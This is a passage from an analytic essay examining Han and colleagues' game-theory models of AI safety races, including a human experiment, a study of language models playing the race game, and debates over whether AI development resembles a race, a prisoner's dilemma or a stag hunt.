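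Pledges resolve the conflict between the teams, which is why the scheme works so well by the model's own standard, but they do nothing about a conflict between the teams and the public. If a setback does outsiders harm equal to ten times what a safe team earns, safety is better overall above a risk of 0.04, yet teams would refuse to pledge at any risk up to 0.33. They would then be free to work unsafely in the range where outsiders most need protection. The paper's claim of "socially beneficial outcomes" in all short races holds only if the racing teams make up the whole of society.

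Counting earnings per race would give two teams that pledge 5,000 each and two unsafe teams 5,000 × (1 − p_r) each, so pledging would earn more at any risk above zero. The case for voluntary commitments therefore holds up better under this change than the warning against sanctions does.

Other arguments for light regulation do not depend on the innovation zone. Han and colleagues mention that strict rules can be harder on start-ups than on large companies and so help a few firms dominate a market. The equations do not include this effect, since all the teams in them are alike.

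### Are there real values for s, c and p_r?

Han's group reuses the values b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 from paper to paper as illustrations, and does not present them as estimates for any particular AI project. Cimpeanu and colleagues vary the speed advantage from 1 to 5 and the risk from 0 to 1, but they keep b at 4 and c at 1. Their simulations therefore do not test how much the long-race results depend on the cost of safety.

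The paper on voluntary commitments links the lack of early data on risk and speed to a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to control.

A company's accounts could give a rough figure for c. Estimating s would require comparing similar projects with and without a given precaution, since a project may be fast for many other reasons. The setback risk is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, because severe failures are rare and the model uses a single number for everything from a commercial setback to a disaster.

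Han and colleagues present voluntary commitments as a way around this problem, because the regulator no longer has to estimate anything. But teams in the model copy one another based on average payoffs that already include the risk, whereas real developers see only how particular projects turned out. If one in twenty unsafe projects ends in disaster, a developer who has watched ten of them has about a 60% chance of having seen no disasters. That developer may then refuse to pledge because the risk looks like zero.

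## Does real AI competition look like this race?

In the most direct test of Han's race model so far, people played it as a game for small sums of money. Fernández Domingos and Han published the results in July 2026. Han was testing his own model, with funding from the Future of Life Institute.

### People playing the race

The experiment paired online participants and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In each round, a player chooses SAFE, which moves them forward 1 step, or UNSAFE, which moves them forward 1.5. A race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. UNSAFE also earns more points in every round. UNSAFE earns 2.4 points and SAFE earns 1 if the rival plays SAFE, while UNSAFE earns 2 and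 SAFE earns 0.6 if the rival plays UNSAFE.

Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment group. The main analysis covers 338 people.

These maximum risks put one group in each of Han's three zones. Two players who always choose SAFE can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose UNSAFE can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. The pair therefore does better by always choosing SAFE when the maximum risk is above 0.13, and always choosing SAFE is risk-dominant over always choosing UNSAFE when it is above 0.66.

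Fernández Domingos and Han model the game with the three strategies from the baseline model and a fourth that opens with UNSAFE and then copies the rival's last action. Earlier race models often left out this fourth strategy, but many participants opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival. The table compares what people did from the second round on with the model's predictions when players strongly favour successful strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives these predictions.

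| Maximum risk | Zone | Predicted UNSAFE choices | Observed UNSAFE choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Dilemma | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | Compliance | 2% | 56% |

The predicted switch to safety at 90% did not happen. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the hypothesis that players would choose SAFE more often at 90% than at 60%. They had also expected choices to depend on players' general attitude to risk, which they measured with a separate choice between gambles. The data supported neither hypothesis.

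The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as the model predicted. This group chose UNSAFE significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in regressions that control for players' backgrounds and account for paired players influencing each other. The groups also differed in where players came from, with South Africa accounting for 69% of players at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%.

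The maximum risk may have mattered so little because a player can win with very little unsafe work. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays SAFE, a single UNSAFE choice wins the whole prize at only a ninth of the maximum risk. Under the game's rules, the expected payoff is 109 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 103 at 60% and 99 at 90%, compared with 59 for playing SAFE throughout. The experiment did not test this explanation. But the same weakness makes occasional corner-cutting profitable in the baseline model's compliance zone, and the players' choices at a 90% maximum risk give reason to doubt that high-risk races can be left alone.

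Fernández Domingos and Han also ran analyses they had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to match their rivals. In the most detailed regression, for a player who had just played SAFE and was roughly level with their rival, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen UNSAFE.

The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both players chose SAFE, the odds of an UNSAFE choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, however, the combined regression coefficients imply that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. In the preregistered version of the regression, the effects of the rival's last choice and of race position both narrowly miss significance at the 5% level.

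The four-strategy model can match the observed averages only if imitation is very weak. At the best-fitting value, β = 0.01, a player copies somebody who earns 50 points more 62% of the time, not far above chance. A model with this much randomness will predict UNSAFE rates fairly close to half almost regardless of the strategies in it. The participants also could not learn from other pairs' results, so the experiment does not test social learning, the process that drives Han's models.

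The experiment also cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, and Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the risk. Since UNSAFE pays more in each round whatever the rival does, people might have chosen it often even without a prize for winning. A comparison group with no prize would help separate the desire to win from the desire for higher payoffs in each round.

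### Language models playing the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published a study in which AI language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing UNSAFE almost every time when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

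It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven compared with people. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs.

The wording also strongly affected the choices. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. The story affected the choices when P meant SAFE but not when Q did. In another test, they described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of UNSAFE choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

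Races with three to five players did not show the steady rise in unsafe work that Han's formula for larger groups would suggest. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence against the formula. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

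### Is a race the wrong picture?

A separate debate concerns whether AI development is a race at all. Most of it is about the United States and China, or about talk of an AI race in general, rather than Han's models.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Companies may have their own reasons to promote the race narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology firms invoke a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

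Han and colleagues accept part of this concern. They invoke the Thomas theorem to argue that belief in a race can produce one. The preprint also lists the effect of rhetoric among the factors the model leaves out.

This reply does not fit well with social learning, because teams in the model copy strategies that have actually earned more. If the prize did not exist, unsafe teams would never collect it, so it would give other teams no reason to copy them. Under these assumptions, a false belief could start a race but could not sustain it unless somebody, such as an investor or a government, paid developers for appearing to lead.

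Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that competition between the United States and China has no finish line. Either country can gain a temporary lead, but knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Arbel and Tokson conclude that moving faster can help rivals catch up.

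In Han's terms, a contest without a finish line is a long race, in which teams earn mostly from individual rounds. The objection therefore challenges the use of his short-race results for AI, but not the whole model. Arbel and Tokson want governments to give up the race framing partly for safety, yet Han and his co-authors sometimes recommend more risk-taking in long races.

If knowledge leaks, cutting corners may also give a smaller speed advantage. Reducing this advantage, s, from 1.5 to 1.1 moves the short-race boundaries from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.09 and 0.70. The innovation zone shrinks, but most of the range is still a dilemma because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

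A finish line is most plausible for AI that can improve itself, because a small lead might then grow into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would grow this way because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. If their forecast is wrong, the short race becomes the more relevant model.

Han and colleagues could also answer that they never assumed a single worldwide race. The preprint defines the prize as supremacy "in a domain X" and refers to races for different kinds of supremacy, which would allow many separate races in particular markets. But they do not use this to answer critics, and they acknowledge that artificial general intelligence would probably require combining the results of several races, which the model does not cover.

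Other critics accept that there is a race but question its payoffs. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model to make a related argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

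In the essay's model, two sides can each build superintelligent AI or hold back, and nothing changes if neither builds. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of its AI and loses D if it does not. If the probability of losing control is q, holding back is better than building alone when

q > W/(W + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold risk is 10%. Above that, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but would still build if the other built. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and the sides can reach the better one if they trust each other.

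In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to states. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also risk war and loss of control, so states should prefer mutual restraint. The main obstacle is then verifying that other states are holding back. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, and finds that this leads to mutual sabotage.

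At s = 1.5, Han's short race is a prisoner's dilemma for risks between 0.33 and 0.67 and a stag hunt for higher risks. Between 0.67 and 0.78, social learning still leads to unsafe work, but teams that could trust each other to be safe would have no reason to cheat. In that range, reliable verification might be enough to make teams work safely without sanctions.

Cooperation means different things in these models. For Katzke and Futerman, and in the essay, it means not building superintelligence. In Han's model, a safe team still builds its AI, only more slowly, so the model cannot help decide whether everybody should stop.

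### Competition between developers in 2025 and 2026

Han's short race has one winner, but Arbel and Tokson describe a market in which AI companies change places on the leaderboards every month and many customers choose models by cost and convenience. That market looks more like the one for intermediate products in Han's model, which teams share in proportion to their speeds, than like the final prize.

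This difference greatly affects the results. Suppose that the teams also divide the final prize in proportion to their speeds, as soon as the faster team finishes. At s = 1.5, an unsafe team racing a safe rival then gets 60% of the prize instead of all of it. Under the baseline equations, the upper boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.33, where it meets the lower one, and the dilemma zone disappears. The behaviour that spreads is then also the best for the teams as a group, although people outside the race may still be at risk.

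In the baseline model, a team that gains an early lead over an equally fast rival never loses it. Frequent changes of leader count against this feature, but there could still be a decisive prize, because companies could trade places for years before one took a permanent lead.

The conditional strategy has a partial counterpart in company policy. As of April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A conditionally safe team in Han's model drops all precautions as soon as its rival does, so the policy is closer to the model with many levels of safety that Han and his co-authors have proposed as future work.

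Real developers can also negotiate, which the baseline model does not allow. An article in Time makes the same point about simple arms race models in general, noting that people can talk to each other, make commitments and check whether others keep them. Han's model of voluntary commitments includes such pledges, but it assumes that somebody can tell when a team has broken one.
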